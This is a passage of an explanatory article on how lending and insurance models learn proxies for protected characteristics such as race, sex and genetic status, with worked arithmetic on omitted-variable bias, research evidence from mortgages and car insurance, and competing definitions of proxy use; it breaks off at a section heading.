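# Limits on what models may infer: how lending and insurance systems learn proxies for protected characteristics

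## What a model is told and what it is left to infer

Lenders and insurers use statistical models to estimate how likely a person is to default on a loan or make a claim, and they use those estimates to approve applications and set prices. Laws and company policies forbid them to base these decisions on certain traits, called protected characteristics, which include race, sex, age and genetic status. The traditional way to comply is to leave the protected characteristic out of the data. This can fail because other facts about a person, such as an address or a shopping habit, may stand in for the missing one. An input that does this, alone or in combination with others, is called a proxy.

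Two law professors, Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, imagine a life insurer that leaves its pricing to a machine-learning model. Applicants who belong to a particular Facebook group turn out to pay more. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to testing for BRCA variants, inherited gene variants that sharply raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Nobody at the insurer told the model to look for genetic risk. The insurer wanted low future claims and said nothing else. But members of the group are likelier than other people to have a family connection to these cancers, so membership carries information about an applicant's genes, and genes bear on how long people live. (US states differ on whether a life insurer may use genetic information at all; the example bites where a rule forbids it.)

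The model's inputs are the facts the insurer gives it about each applicant, and its target is the outcome the insurer wants to predict, here the cost of claims. To train the model, the insurer uses records of past and existing customers whose claims it already knows. A program adjusts the model until its predictions fit those claims as well as possible, and the insurer then applies the model to new applicants. A traditional statistician would have had to think of the Facebook group before adding it to the formula, and would have had some reason for adding it. According to Prince and Schwarcz, training starts without a theory about which facts matter and doesn't explain why they do.

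A model is called blind if its training inputs include no protected characteristic, and aware if they include one. The imagined insurer's model is blind to genes.

### What the brief contains

A firm that commissions a model writes down a fair amount. For the life insurer, the specification might contain:

- a target, say the claims paid on a policy over its first twenty years;
- the data, meaning application forms, old policies and claims, and whatever the insurer buys from outside, which these days can include records of online activity;
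- an accuracy measure, which scores the predictions against outcomes for customers whose records the insurer kept out of training;
- the barred inputs: race, genetic test results, perhaps also an obvious substitute such as family history of cancer.

Some real briefs give less information than this. The insurer Liberty Mutual sponsored a public contest to predict fire losses on its policies, which Guller and Goldburd (2015) describe from a contestant's side in *The Kaggle Challenge*. The 634 teams received 452,061 policy records, of which 1,188 had a claim. They also received a target (losses relative to the amount of insurance), 300 possible inputs and a scoring rule. The inputs, all anonymised, included 10 variables on crime and 37 "geodemographic" ones, so a contestant knew roughly what family a column came from but not what it measured. Guller and Goldburd reduced the geodemographic columns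 to summary scores by fitting those columns alone to the fire losses. Each score described something about a place that nobody had requested or named. They do not report whether the scores tracked the race or income of residents, and this may not have mattered much, since they found little information in the crime, weather and geodemographic variables. Still, nothing in the contest as they describe it would have prompted a team to check.

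Insurers that file a pricing model with a regulator must answer more detailed questions. The draft *Model Review Manual* from the NAIC (2025), the association of US state insurance regulators, lists what its staff need to review a model. For a neural network, this includes the target and its definition, what the insurer is optimising, the source of each dataset, known errors in the data, and performance on test data. If the model uses photographs, the insurer must also state the season in which they were taken. The manual lists steps against unfair discrimination as information "sometimes needed", and no item covers what the model is allowed to infer about a policyholder. NAIC staff also run no separate analysis for correlation with unlawful characteristics. They leave compliance to the states, though a white paper attached to the manual tells state regulators to compare individual inputs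 and outputs with the practices their state allows.

Banks get similar advice. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other bank regulators, advises starting development with a clear statement of purpose, which then guides the choice of data, methods and tests. The nonbinding guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Its examples are harms to the bank itself, such as financial loss and errors in financial statements. A loan price that reflects a guess at the applicant's ethnicity does not clearly fit any of them.

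Accounts of a pricing model tend to leave out what it infers between the inputs and the price. A model may in effect reconstruct a fact about a person that appears in no column, for instance that an applicant probably carries a BRCA variant. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes this as "effectively reconstructing the forbidden attribute through neutral features". The reconstructed fact need not be labelled anywhere in the model. Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, describes how insurers can turn claim notes and images into embeddings, long rows of numbers whose individual coordinates may have no meaning that anyone can state. Someone checking these embeddings against a list of barred columns would find nothing to remove.

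The inference boundary is the line between what a model may infer about a person and use, and what it may not. The boundary is unspecified if nobody has written it down. An inference specification is a document that sets out the boundary for one model and one purpose.

If the life insurer leaves genetic test results out of the data, it still needs a separate rule to limit what the model may infer from everything else. The rule could be that no price may depend on an estimate of the applicant's genetic status, whatever the estimate comes from. The insurer in the example omits the test results but has no such rule. An insurer could also have the rule and still hold genetic data, if it used them only to check that its prices did not depend on genes. Prince and Schwarcz recommend something close to this when they propose that firms be allowed, and perhaps obliged, to collect data on protected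 characteristics so that someone can test for proxies.

### Why silence works as permission

Training reduces a model's error on the training records, and patterns that reduce it equally count as equally good, even if the lender or insurer would object to one of them. A new employee with an incomplete brief, by contrast, usually fills the gaps with some sense of what the employer would object to.

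In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues made an early statement of this point and tested it on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. They changed each training picture too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that an existing classifier put it in a different category, and then relabelled it with that category. To a person, the new pictures simply looked mislabelled, with a dog labelled "cat", for example. A new classifier trained on them still did well on ordinary pictures with correct labels, so it must have learned patterns that people can't see but that do predict the correct category.

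The hidden patterns in these images had nothing to do with anyone's race or genes, but the role of the training objective is also relevant to insurance models. Ilyas and colleagues write that classifiers trained only for accuracy tend to use "any available signal", and standard training distinguishes between patterns only by how useful they are. To get a classifier that relied less on the invisible patterns, the researchers had to change the objective or filter those patterns out of the data, because merely wanting the classifier to ignore them would have had no effect.

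*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives a more general version of the argument. It considers a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because an objective that covers only one aspect of the room gives no weight to the rest. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the objective still won't cover damage to the electrical sockets or the walls.

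The comparison is loose, since a robot rearranges a room and a pricing model only outputs a number, but the life insurer would have the same problem if it tried to bar proxies one at a time. It could remove family history and then the Facebook group, but Prince and Schwarcz expect a model without the intuitive proxies to use less intuitive ones. They mention television viewing, spending habits and location data as possible stand-ins for a genetic test. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* (2026), calls accuracy without fairness constraints the default design for most machine-learning models.

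Training favours reconstructing a protected characteristic only where doing so improves the prediction, an effect related to omitted-variable bias. Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination by such models "virtually inevitable" only for characteristics that help predict the target in a way that no available neutral data capture more directly. Where a characteristic has no link to the target, they hold that proxy discrimination cannot happen, though unequal outcomes can. Their life insurer is hypothetical, and they deduce the inevitability from how training works, so their argument cannot be used to estimate how large the effect is in any actual portfolio.

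### Unequal outcomes, proxies and errors

Someone who hears about the life insurer's prices is likely to say that the model is biased, which could mean several things.

Suppose that Black applicants pay more on average because of the Facebook group. That would be an unequal outcome, and a plausible one given whom the group serves. Prince and Schwarcz nevertheless argue that the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genetic status and probably not on race. On their account proxy discrimination requires a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, and it requires more: the practice must be useful to the firm at least partly because of its link to membership of that group. (Competing definitions exist, and some are more exact.)

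They reason that if the model had each applicant's actual genetic predisposition to cancer, membership of the Facebook group would probably stop predicting claims, because membership was useful only as information about genes. If the model had each applicant's race instead, membership would predict claims as well as before. They therefore call the extra cost to Black applicants, though real, "fortuitous". This verdict on race depends on their stated assumption that variables like income and access to healthcare can explain any difference in life expectancy between African Americans and other applicants. If the insurer has no data on those variables, race itself may help to predict claims, group membership may predict them partly through its link with race, and "probably not" becomes harder to defend. Running the comparison for genes also requires the genetic data that the insurer has barred.

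Actual premiums can contain both effects. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) compares lump-sum premiums across three racial groups under different modelling assumptions. Premiums from a model blind to race still differed by race. A gap remained after a reweighting method removed the indirect effects of race, which reach the price through other inputs. The paper attributes the remaining gap to those inputs in their own right. The indirect effects in the blind premiums were substantial for Black policyholders and much weaker for the group labelled "Other". Someone looking only at the blind premiums could not have told how much of each gap came through proxies. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) treats proxy discrimination as different in kind from the group-fairness measures common in machine learning, which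 compare results between groups.

Errors in data are a separate problem from proxies. If a data broker confuses two women with the same name and records the wrong one as a member of the Facebook group, she pays more because of a false record, and the insurer can fix the problem by correcting it. A proxy can work from accurate records. Prince's slides, *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, list errors in data separately from discrimination. Cleaner data may even make the proxy work better, since the more reliably the insurer knows who belongs to the group, the more membership reveals about genes. An accurate record can still lead to a wrong inference about an individual. For example, a nurse who joined the group through her work and has no family history of cancer pays for a risk that she does not carry.

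Real cases are harder to classify than thought experiments. US car and home insurers routinely set prices using credit information, which predicts claims, and critics say it stands in for race and income. Prince and Schwarcz accept that the practice almost certainly falls more heavily on low-income and minority policyholders. But they read much of the available evidence as indicating that credit information predicts claims because it measures how careful a policyholder is. If they are right, the practice produces unequal outcomes without using a proxy for race or income.

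US law divides complaints like these into two categories, which do not correspond exactly to the distinctions above. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. It includes deliberately using a stand-in for that characteristic, as in redlining, where financial firms refused to serve predominantly African American neighbourhoods in order to covertly refuse the people who lived there. Disparate impact means a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, regardless of intent. Once a complainant has shown the disproportion, the firm must show a business need for the practice, and it may still lose if a less discriminatory alternative would have met that need.

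The life insurer did not intend to harm anyone, so its case would fall under disparate impact. Prince and Schwarcz class unintentional proxy discrimination as one form of disparate impact. The insurer may not know that its model uses membership in the Facebook group, or may know this but not why membership predicts claims. Prince and Schwarcz would call the discrimination intentional only if a person built an illicit aim or method into the model, or at least learned that it was discriminating and kept using it.

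## How a model learns a proxy for a characteristic it never sees

The life insurer imagined by Prince and Schwarcz gave its model no genetic data, but members of the Facebook group still paid more because of what their membership suggested about their genes. Economists would recognise this as omitted-variable bias, a regression problem much older than machine learning. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) looked at models that set prices or eligibility and may not use race, sex or age, but may use correlated inputs such as zip codes and credit scores. They call the problem "simply classic omitted variable bias". If a model lacks a characteristic that predicts the outcome, an input correlated with that characteristic partly stands in for it, which biases the estimate of the input's own effect.

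### One input

Take an insurer with two groups of customers, equal in size. The protected characteristic A is 1 for everyone in one group and 0 for everyone in the other. The insurer may not use A. It may use X, a flag for certain occupations, which is 1 for 80% of the customers with A = 1 and for 20% of the customers with A = 0. A customer's expected claim cost, in dollars a year, is

cost = 400 + 100X + 200A

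The occupation adds 100 to anyone's expected cost, and A adds 200. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Given enough records, an aware model would recover all three numbers, but the insurer trains a blind model.

The blind model's only input is X, so it can produce just two prices. Training minimises the squared error by setting each price at the average cost of the customers charged that price. Because the groups are equal in size, 80% of the customers with the flag have A = 1, so their average cost is 400 + 100 + (200 × 0.8) = 660. Only 20% of the customers without the flag have A = 1, and their average cost is 400 + (200 × 0.2) = 440.

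The flag therefore adds 220 to the price, of which 100 is due to the occupation itself. The other 120 is the proxy effect. The share of customers with A = 1 is 0.6 higher among those with the flag, and 200 × 0.6 = 120.

The same steps work for any numbers. Write the cost as a + bX + cA, plus noise that has nothing to do with X or A. Then describe how A varies with X by fitting a straight line, A = p + qX, plus a remainder uncorrelated with X. The slope q is the covariance of X and A divided by the variance of X. For two yes-or-no variables this is just the difference in shares, 0.6 in the example. Putting the second equation into the first gives

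cost = (a + cp) + (b + cq)X + leftover noise

A regression of cost on X alone gives X the weight b + cq, and no analysis of X and cost alone could separate the two parts. The term cq, the omitted-variable bias, depends on the size of the groups and on how common the flag is in each. If customers with A = 1 made up a tenth of the portfolio, with the flag rates still at 80% and 20%, the proxy effect would fall from 120 to about 56, because most customers with the flag would then come from the other group.

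"Bias" is a slightly misleading word here. The weight of 220 is a biased estimate of what the occupation does to costs. As a prediction, though, 660 is exactly right on average for customers with the flag, and 440 for customers without it. Premiums add up to claims, with both averaging 550. If the insurer tests the model on customers whose records it kept out of training, the model will pass, and no better use of X exists. The problem only shows when someone breaks the customers down by A:

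| Protected characteristic | Occupation flag | Share of customers | Expected cost | Blind price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | yes | 40% | 700 | 660 |
| A = 1 | no | 10% | 600 | 440 |
| A = 0 | yes | 10% | 500 | 660 |
| A = 0 | no | 40% | 400 | 440 |

The customers who overpay most relative to their expected cost have A = 0 and an occupation that is common among customers with A = 1. They pay 660 against an expected cost of 500. Customers with A = 1 pay 616 on average, which is less than the 680 they cost but 132 more than the 484 that customers with A = 0 pay. The occupation's own effect accounts for 60 of the 132, and the proxy effect accounts for 72.

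The group with A = 1 has no grounds to complain about its total price, because an aware model would charge it more. But if the insurer has a rule that no price may depend on an estimate of A, the 120 included in the weight on X breaks that rule, no matter who pays it.

### Many inputs

With more inputs the algebra hardly changes. As long as A adds the same amount to everyone's cost, the most accurate blind prediction is

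what the inputs explain in their own right + 200 × the probability that A = 1, given all the inputs

With the single flag, that probability was either 0.8 or 0.2. With more inputs it moves closer to 0 or 1 for most customers, and the blind price moves closer to the aware one. The weights on all the inputs together encode this probability. Training only keeps whatever reduces the error, so Prince and Schwarcz are speaking figuratively when they write that such systems "seek out" proxies.

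A model can learn a proxy from inputs that are each only weakly related to the characteristic. Suppose that the insurer drops the occupation flag and instead has a set of minor yes-or-no facts, each true of 60% of customers with A = 1 and 40% of the others. If the facts are unrelated to each other within each group, each one that is true of a customer multiplies the odds of A = 1 by 1.5, and each one that is false divides them by 1.5. A customer for whom eight facts out of ten are true has odds of about 11 to 1, a probability of 92%. With seventeen such facts, guessing A = 1 whenever most of them are true sorts customers into the right group 80% of the time, which is as good as the occupation flag. With twenty-five, it's 85%. Real inputs overlap a good deal, so reaching the same accuracy would take more of them.

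Lenders can have thousands of facts about an applicant. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, mentions a car-loan company that went from using a few characteristics to 2,700, and a lender, since closed, that advertised 20,000 data points per customer. She also describes a study by Tobias Berg and colleagues of a furniture website, where details such as a shopper's device and operating system predicted default slightly better than credit bureau scores did. The studyddressed default, not race or age, but it shows how much information a set of seemingly trivial facts can contain. The wording of free text on an application is another possible source of information.

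Flexible models can also use combinations of inputs that a simple regression would miss. Andrea is normally a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany. In a portfolio split evenly between the two countries, the name alone barely helps predict a customer's sex and the country alone doesn't help at all, but the two together predict it with near certainty. A linear regression gives each input a fixed weight and adds the results, so it can't use the combination unless an analyst creates a special input for it. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which splits the records by one input after another, so it can split by country and then by name without anyone specifying the combination. An analyst who checked each input separately for a link with sex would have approved both.

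### What happens when the insurer removes a proxy

The occupation example can be extended by adding a shopping habit that 70% of customers with A = 1 and 30% of the others have. The habit has no effect on claims, and within each group it is unrelated to occupation. A linear blind model with both inputs gives the occupation flag a weight of about 207 and the shopping habit a weight of about 54. The habit's entire weight is therefore a proxy effect.

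Suppose a reviewer at the insurer notices how closely the occupation flag tracks A and has the flag removed. When the insurer retrains the model, the weight on the shopping habit rises from 54 to 104. Of the 104, 80 comes from the habit's link to A, which the model previously captured partly through occupation. The other 24 comes from occupation itself, since shoppers with the habit are more likely to have the flagged jobs. The shopping habit is now near the top of the list of rating factors, although nobody chose it as a replacement.

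Removing the occupation cuts the difference between the two groups' average prices from about 146 to about 42, because the shopping habit is a weaker signal of A than the occupation was. How much dropping a proxy helps depends on what else is in the data. If the insurer kept adding inputs that reveal A, the difference would climb towards 260, the level an aware model would produce. The removal also discards the 100 that the occupation really does add to costs. Pope and Sydnor propose a method that removes the proxy effect while keeping the contentious input in the model, and they present its accuracy as the advantage over an outright ban.

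### Three reasons a protected characteristic predicts

In the example, A adds 200. Whether better data could shrink that number depends on why A predicts costs. Prince and Schwarcz distinguish three kinds of proxy discrimination according to that reason.

They call proxy discrimination causal when the protected characteristic itself brings about the outcome, and their example is Huntington's disease. People with more than a threshold number of repeats in one gene essentially always develop the disease, people below the threshold never do, and no other gene or environmental factor helps to predict who will. If a law bars the genetic test, a model could instead use family history or visits to a support group's website. More data of other kinds would not make the gene redundant, because it would only give the model more ways to estimate the test result.

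In the opaque case, the characteristic predicts the outcome through something that nobody can yet measure or obtain. Young women make fewer car insurance claims than young men partly because they tend to drive more carefully, and the insurer would like to know how carefully each person drives. As long as care is hard to quantify, sex carries information that the permitted data lack, and a ban on using sex will push the model towards stand-ins for it. Telematics devices can change this by recording how someone drives, including how often they brake suddenly. An insurer with that record has less need to guess the driver's sex.

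In the indirect case, the characteristic is predictive only because it correlates with something measurable that is missing from the data. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a job for which height matters. The employer's model has no data on height and may not use sex, so it relies on applicants' Netflix viewing, which is a clue to their sex and therefore to their height. If the employer supplies the heights, neither sex nor viewing data improves the model's predictions.

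Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination "virtually inevitable" only in the causal and opaque cases, where they describe the protected characteristic as "directly predictive". They consider indirect proxy discrimination possible but "hardly inevitable", and expect it to decline as firms add data.

These categories depend on what data is available as much as on the model. By Prince and Schwarcz's account, if telematics records come on the market and an insurer doesn't buy them, its proxy discrimination by sex changes from opaque to indirect, even though its prices stay the same. A single characteristic can also belong to all three categories. Women live longer than men partly because of hormones (causal), perhaps partly because of hard-to-measure social factors such as the self-esteem that comes with caring for others (opaque), and partly because of differences in smoking and hazardous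 work (indirect). If a life insurer collected smoking histories, sex would add less to its predictions, but it would still add something. Prince and Schwarcz accept that telling the three apart in a real model is immensely difficult, which limits how useful the categories are for predicting problems.

### How inevitable is "virtually inevitable"?

An input's proxy effect is c times q, where c is how much the protected characteristic A would add to the prediction beyond the permitted inputs, and q is how much the input reveals about A. If either is zero, there is no proxy effect.

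The first can be zero even when the protected group is much more expensive to insure. In a modified version of the example, the whole effect of A comes from mileage. High mileage adds 250 to the expected cost, and 90% of customers with A = 1 drive high mileages, compared with 10% of the others. Within each group, mileage is unrelated to occupation. The cost is now 375 + 100X + 250M, where M is 1 for high mileage. The average costs of the four kinds of customer in the table stay the same. The blind prices of 660 and 440 also stay the same if the insurer has no mileage data.

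The insurer then obtains odometer readings and retrains the model with them. The weight on the occupation flag falls from 220 to exactly 100. An aware model with the same inputs would give A a weight of zero, so no input can stand in for A. The occupation flag still predicts A as well as it did before, and mileage predicts A even better. But neither is now acting as a proxy in Prince and Schwarcz's sense, because none of their usefulness comes from their link to A.

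Better data removed the proxy effect but increased the difference between the groups' average prices from 132 to 260. Anyone who measured proxy discrimination by that difference would have wrongly concluded that the discrimination had increased.

Prince and Schwarcz cite a real case in which a suspected proxy turned out not to be one. A 2017 study by Darcy Steeg Morris, Schwarcz himself and Joshua Teitelbaum examined one insurer's use of credit-based scores and found no disparate impact by income, and so no proxy for income. Prince and Schwarcz also quote the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who hold that when a model has a large number of inputs, membership of a protected class will often no longer matter to the prediction. The 2017 study covers only one insurer and one characteristic, but it shows that a score's correlation with poverty does not prove that the score is acting as a proxy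 for income.

Credit data may offer another example. Gillis points out that FICO scores, the standard US credit scores, reflect mortgage payments but not rent paid on time, and that renting is more common among minorities. A lender with rental records could measure reliability more directly and depend less on the score. She cites researchers at the Philadelphia Federal Reserve who found that ratings by the online lender LendingClub became less correlated with FICO scores over the years as it used more alternative data. This is consistent with her point, but it doesn't show whether the new data were better measures of reliability or new proxies, because the correlation would fall in either case.

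The other factor, q, is harder to get to zero. It is zero only if no combination of inputs reveals anything about A, and the arithmetic of weak signals suggests that large commercial datasets will almost never meet that condition. The case for the word "inevitable" is that c is nonzero by definition when a characteristic is directly predictive, and q is nonzero in practice when there is enough data.

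But a product of two non-zero numbers can still be tiny. If A added 5 to the expected cost instead of 200, the occupation flag would carry a proxy effect of 3. Models also learn from a limited number of noisy records, which makes faint patterns hard to detect. Very few policies in the Liberty Mutual contest had a claim, for instance. Modellers often use methods that shrink or discard weak inputs because such patterns tend to be flukes. A gene as rare as the one for Huntington's disease might produce no detectable pattern in an ordinary insurer's claims, even though it is a very clear case of a causal characteristic. Prince and Schwarcz seem right that training pushes models toward proxies, but somebody still has to measure the effect in each portfolio.

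### Evidence from mortgages

The proxy effect is hard to measure because replacing a simple model with a flexible one changes two things at once. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) separate them in *Predictably Unequal?*. A better statistical model can affect racial groups differently because it captures the true relationship between the inputs and default more closely, which they call flexibility. The proxy effect corresponds to the other reason, which they call triangulation, where the model infers an excluded characteristic from the remaining inputs.

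A more flexible model can widen the gap in predicted risk between racial groups without reconstructing anything about race. Suppose a lender sorts borrowers into three equal bands by how much debt they carry, default rates in the bands are 2%, 2% and 8%, and race makes no difference within any band. A straight line fitted to these rates predicts 1%, 4% and 7%, while a flexible model predicts all three correctly. If minority borrowers are concentrated in the band with the most debt, the flexible model raises their predicted risk from 7% to 8% and lowers the middle band's from 4% to 2%.

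One way to test whether a flexible model outperforms a simple one because it reconstructs race is to give race to the simple model directly. If that hardly improves the simple model's predictions, reconstructing race is unlikely to explain much of the flexible model's advantage.

Fuster and colleagues predicted default on US mortgages with traditional and machine-learning models, then estimated how the predictions would affect lending. The machine-learning model would give somewhat more borrowers access to credit and slightly narrow the differences in acceptance rates between racial and ethnic groups. It would also widen the differences in interest rates, with Black and Hispanic borrowers paying more. Fuster and colleagues attribute these changes mainly to the model's flexibility in relating borrowers' characteristics to default, and not to triangulation, in which a model infers race or ethnicity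 from other characteristics.

This is probably the most important evidence against assuming that any widening gap comes from a model indirectly inferring race. But the result is now dated, because it comes from mortgage records, which are narrower than the data some lenders have since started to buy, and triangulation will probably increase as models use more inputs. The result also does not carry over to characteristics such as age or genetic status, which may be linked more directly to the outcome.

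Gillis tested how well a model could predict age and marital status from an applicant's other data. She used a dataset of mortgage applications compiled by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, with more than 40 variables per applicant, and removed each characteristic in turn before predicting it from the rest. Her model achieved an AUC of 0.84 for age, coded as above or below the local median, and 0.9 for marital status. An AUC of 0.84 means that if one picks an applicant at random from each age group, the model rates the older one as more likely to be in the older group 84% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Most of the variables were traditional ones, so Gillis treats the scores as a lower bound on what lenders with richer data could achieve.

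Gillis removed only the characteristic she was predicting, so other protected characteristics may have helped the prediction, as marital status might when predicting age. A lender that had to remove all of them would have less information to predict from.

More importantly, these scores are about q. They show that age and marital status can be recovered from a mortgage file, but a model trained to predict default would not necessarily recover them. Doing so also requires c, some predictive value in age or marital status beyond what the file already contains. Gillis makes much the same distinction. She is less worried about characteristics that matter only as stand-ins for something else, since a blind model will tend to learn that other factor instead. For characteristics that bear directly on default, she expects the difference between blind and aware models to shrink and eventually perhaps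 disappear.

Gillis also simulated a lender by training a random forest on 2,000 applicants, without using race, and applying it to 2,000 others. The forest predicted lower risk for white applicants than for minority applicants. Its predictions were also more spread out than those of a linear regression on just four variables, so borrowers' prices would differ more. She notes that the two models differ in both type and number of inputs, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the wider spread.

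The default rates in this exercise are simulated. The dataset records applications but not repayment, so Gillis modelled which applications lenders had turned down and scaled the result to match published default statistics. If the lenders' refusals were partly discriminatory, the simulated defaults would reflect that discrimination. She warns against reading the default figures as real-world observations, and they are best taken as an illustration of how a blind model can produce unequal predictions. The AUC scores are the stronger evidence because they don't depend on the simulation in the same way.

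### A test based on the derivation

Later research has looked more at lending and pricing systems as firms run them. Huang and Hooker (2026) summarise several of these studies in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*. Fu, Huang and Singh (2021) found racial and gender bias in peer-to-peer lending algorithms that had no protected characteristics among their inputs. Hu and colleagues (2025), however, found that microloan algorithms trained on biased human decisions reduced the bias somewhat, even with no fairness constraint.

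Huang and Hooker's own contribution concerns a test based on omitted-variable bias. An analyst who has data on A runs the regression twice, once without A and once with it, and measures how much the coefficient on X changes. In the insurance example, regressing claim costs on X gives a coefficient of 220. Adding A lowers it to 100, so the proxy effect is 120. Huang and Hooker take this coefficient-shift approach from Pope and Sydnor.

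Huang and Hooker then apply this method to premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois. They say auditors usually calculate the uncertainty of the shift as though the two regressions were independent. But both regressions use the same premiums, so their estimates tend to be correlated, and the usual formula greatly overstates that uncertainty. None of the 34 insurers shows proxy discrimination under the usual formula, but with a corrected formula the shift is statistically significant for all 34, and for 16 of them it also exceeds the threshold that Huang and Hooker set. They also report that premiums are between 34 and 158 dollars a year higher in minority zip codes than in white zip codes of comparable risk.

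Huang and Hooker's results don't measure quite the same thing as the 120 in the example, because their regressions use prices, whereas the derivation concerns claims. The blind prices of 660 and 440 depend only on X, so an auditor who regressed them on X would get a weight of 220, and adding A wouldn't change it. The test would find no shift, even though more than half of the model's weight on X is proxy effect. A shift in premiums shows instead that prices vary with race in a way that the auditor's list of rating factors doesn't account for. To find the proxy effect inside a rating factor, the auditor would also need claims data.

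Huang and Hooker's data are also coarse, describing zip codes rather than individual drivers, and their measure of race is an estimate. Huang and Hooker therefore present the exercise as an illustration rather than a judgment of any insurer.

The insurance example assumes that the price equals the expected cost. Real insurers also adjust prices to what customers will tolerate. Huang and Hooker cite Huang, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, who find that these adjustments can undo fairness built into the cost model. An insurer that reduced the weight on the occupation flag to 100 could therefore still charge flagged customers more than 100 extra.

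## Deciding what counts as a proxy

Suppose a lender writes into its inference specification that no price may depend on a proxy for race. Whoever checks the model then has to decide whether the credit score is a proxy, and published definitions disagree about inputs like this. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) surveys earlier definitions and finds that they combine a few elements. The two basic ones are capacity, the degree to which an input can recreate the protected characteristic, and proxy use, meaning that the input helps determine the model's output. Some definitions add a condition about results, such as outputs that differ between groups, and others add one about reasons, such as the model using the input because of its capacity.

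Tschantz concludes that no combination of elements is clearly necessary and sufficient for something to be a proxy, and that the word becomes more apt as more of the elements hold. This is probably a fair account of how people talk, but the person writing a specification needs a yes or no for each input.

One invented example can illustrate all the definitions. A lender has two groups of applicants of equal size, and A now denotes race. The lender's blind model has a single input, a flag for a low credit score. The flag is 1 for 60% of applicants with A = 1 and for 30% of the others. In the lender's records, 12% of borrowers with the flag default and 4% of those without it do, so the model predicts 12% and 4%. The average prediction is 8.8% for applicants with A = 1 and 6.4% for the rest.

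### Association plus influence

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) looks for proxies among a model's intermediate calculations as well as its inputs. It defines a model as having proxy use if one of its components is strongly associated with the protected characteristic and influences the output.

Two examples from Datta and colleagues show why they look inside the model. In both, a bank has customers in four zip codes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. The first bank lends only in one white and one Black zip code. Its model uses zip code, which reveals race, but only to check whether an applicant lives in one of those two, which reveals nothing about race. The second bank lends to applicants from the white zip codes and evens out its figures by making offers to people in the Black zip codes who have shown little interest in a loan.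 Its offers have no overall association with race, but one step in its model still separates applicants by race and affects who gets an offer. Datta and colleagues count only the second bank as using a proxy.

In the strictest version of the definition, the component and the characteristic must each determine the other. The practical version, called (ε, δ)-proxy use, sets a minimum ε for association and a minimum δ for influence. The association between a component X and a characteristic Z is

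1 − [H(X given Z) + H(Z given X)] / H(X, Z)

where H measures uncertainty. The result is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Influence is the probability that the output would change if the component took the value it has for some other, randomly chosen person.

A program finds such components by calculating both numbers for every sub-expression in the model's code, such as each test in a decision tree. A "normative judgment oracle", in practice a person or committee, then decides whether each flagged use is acceptable. If the oracle rejects a use, a second program tries replacing nearby expressions with constants. It keeps the replacement that reduces accuracy the least while bringing association or influence below the threshold.

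Datta and colleagues tried this on US census records of about 48,000 people, using predicted income in place of a loan decision and leaving out gender. The resulting decision tree first tested relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife". The repair kept that test but replaced a later test, on education, with a constant, which greatly reduced the first test's influence. The model then met the thresholds, although it still tested relationship status first. In a smaller experiment with Japanese credit applications, the first test was whether the applicant was jobless. That test's association with gender was 0.020, compared with 0.005 for the whole model, and Datta and colleagues suggest that business necessity might excuse it.

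The method needs access to the model's code, and this isn't just a matter of convenience. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on what a model computes can meet four plausible requirements at once. Roughly, these are that:

- using the characteristic openly counts as proxy use;
- swapping an input for a perfect prediction of it makes no difference;
- an input that the model ignores makes no difference;
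- a model whose inputs are independent of the characteristic has no proxy use.

The requirements conflict because a proxy's effect can cancel out in the finished function. Defining a proxy by the model's code avoids the conflict, but then two models that make identical decisions can be judged differently. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately evade their method. The method may also miss a proxy spread thinly across many expressions.

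If the example lender refuses everyone with a low score, the flag has a large influence of about 0.5. The flag's association with race is only 0.035, so whether it counts as a proxy depends on the value the specifier chooses for ε.

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapt the definition to models that add up weighted inputs. They let a component contain any fraction of each weighted input, from none to all. They measure the component's association by its squared correlation with the protected characteristic, and its influence by its variance divided by the variance of the model's output. Allowing fractions matters because a combination of inputs can be more strongly associated with race than any one of them is. In a model that predicted towns' crime rates from 90 inputs, they found a combination of 58 inputs with an association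 of 0.85, while the highest for a single input was 0.73.

By this measure, the credit-score flag has an association with race of 0.09. Yeom and colleagues advise against thresholds much above 0.05, so the flag is a proxy by their standard. With the same 0.05 threshold but the earlier measure, it would not count as a proxy, even though the population and the flag are the same. A threshold therefore means little unless the specification also names the measure.

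Yeom and colleagues also let whoever defines the test exempt one input whose use seems justified. A component that counts as a proxy is then excused if it would no longer be a proxy without the exempt input and if its association with the characteristic exceeds the exempt input's association by less than a set tolerance. If the lender exempts the credit score and sets the tolerance at 0.02, the score alone is excused, but a blend of the score and zip code with an association of 0.15 is not, even if the zip-code part would be too weak to count as a proxy by itself.

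Defining a proxy by association and influence leaves out why the input is useful. In Tschantz's counterexample, a test for the sickle-cell gene variant is associated with race, and a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia would rely on it heavily. But the test bears directly on the disease, so calling it a proxy for race seems odd however strong the association.

### Paths in a causal graph

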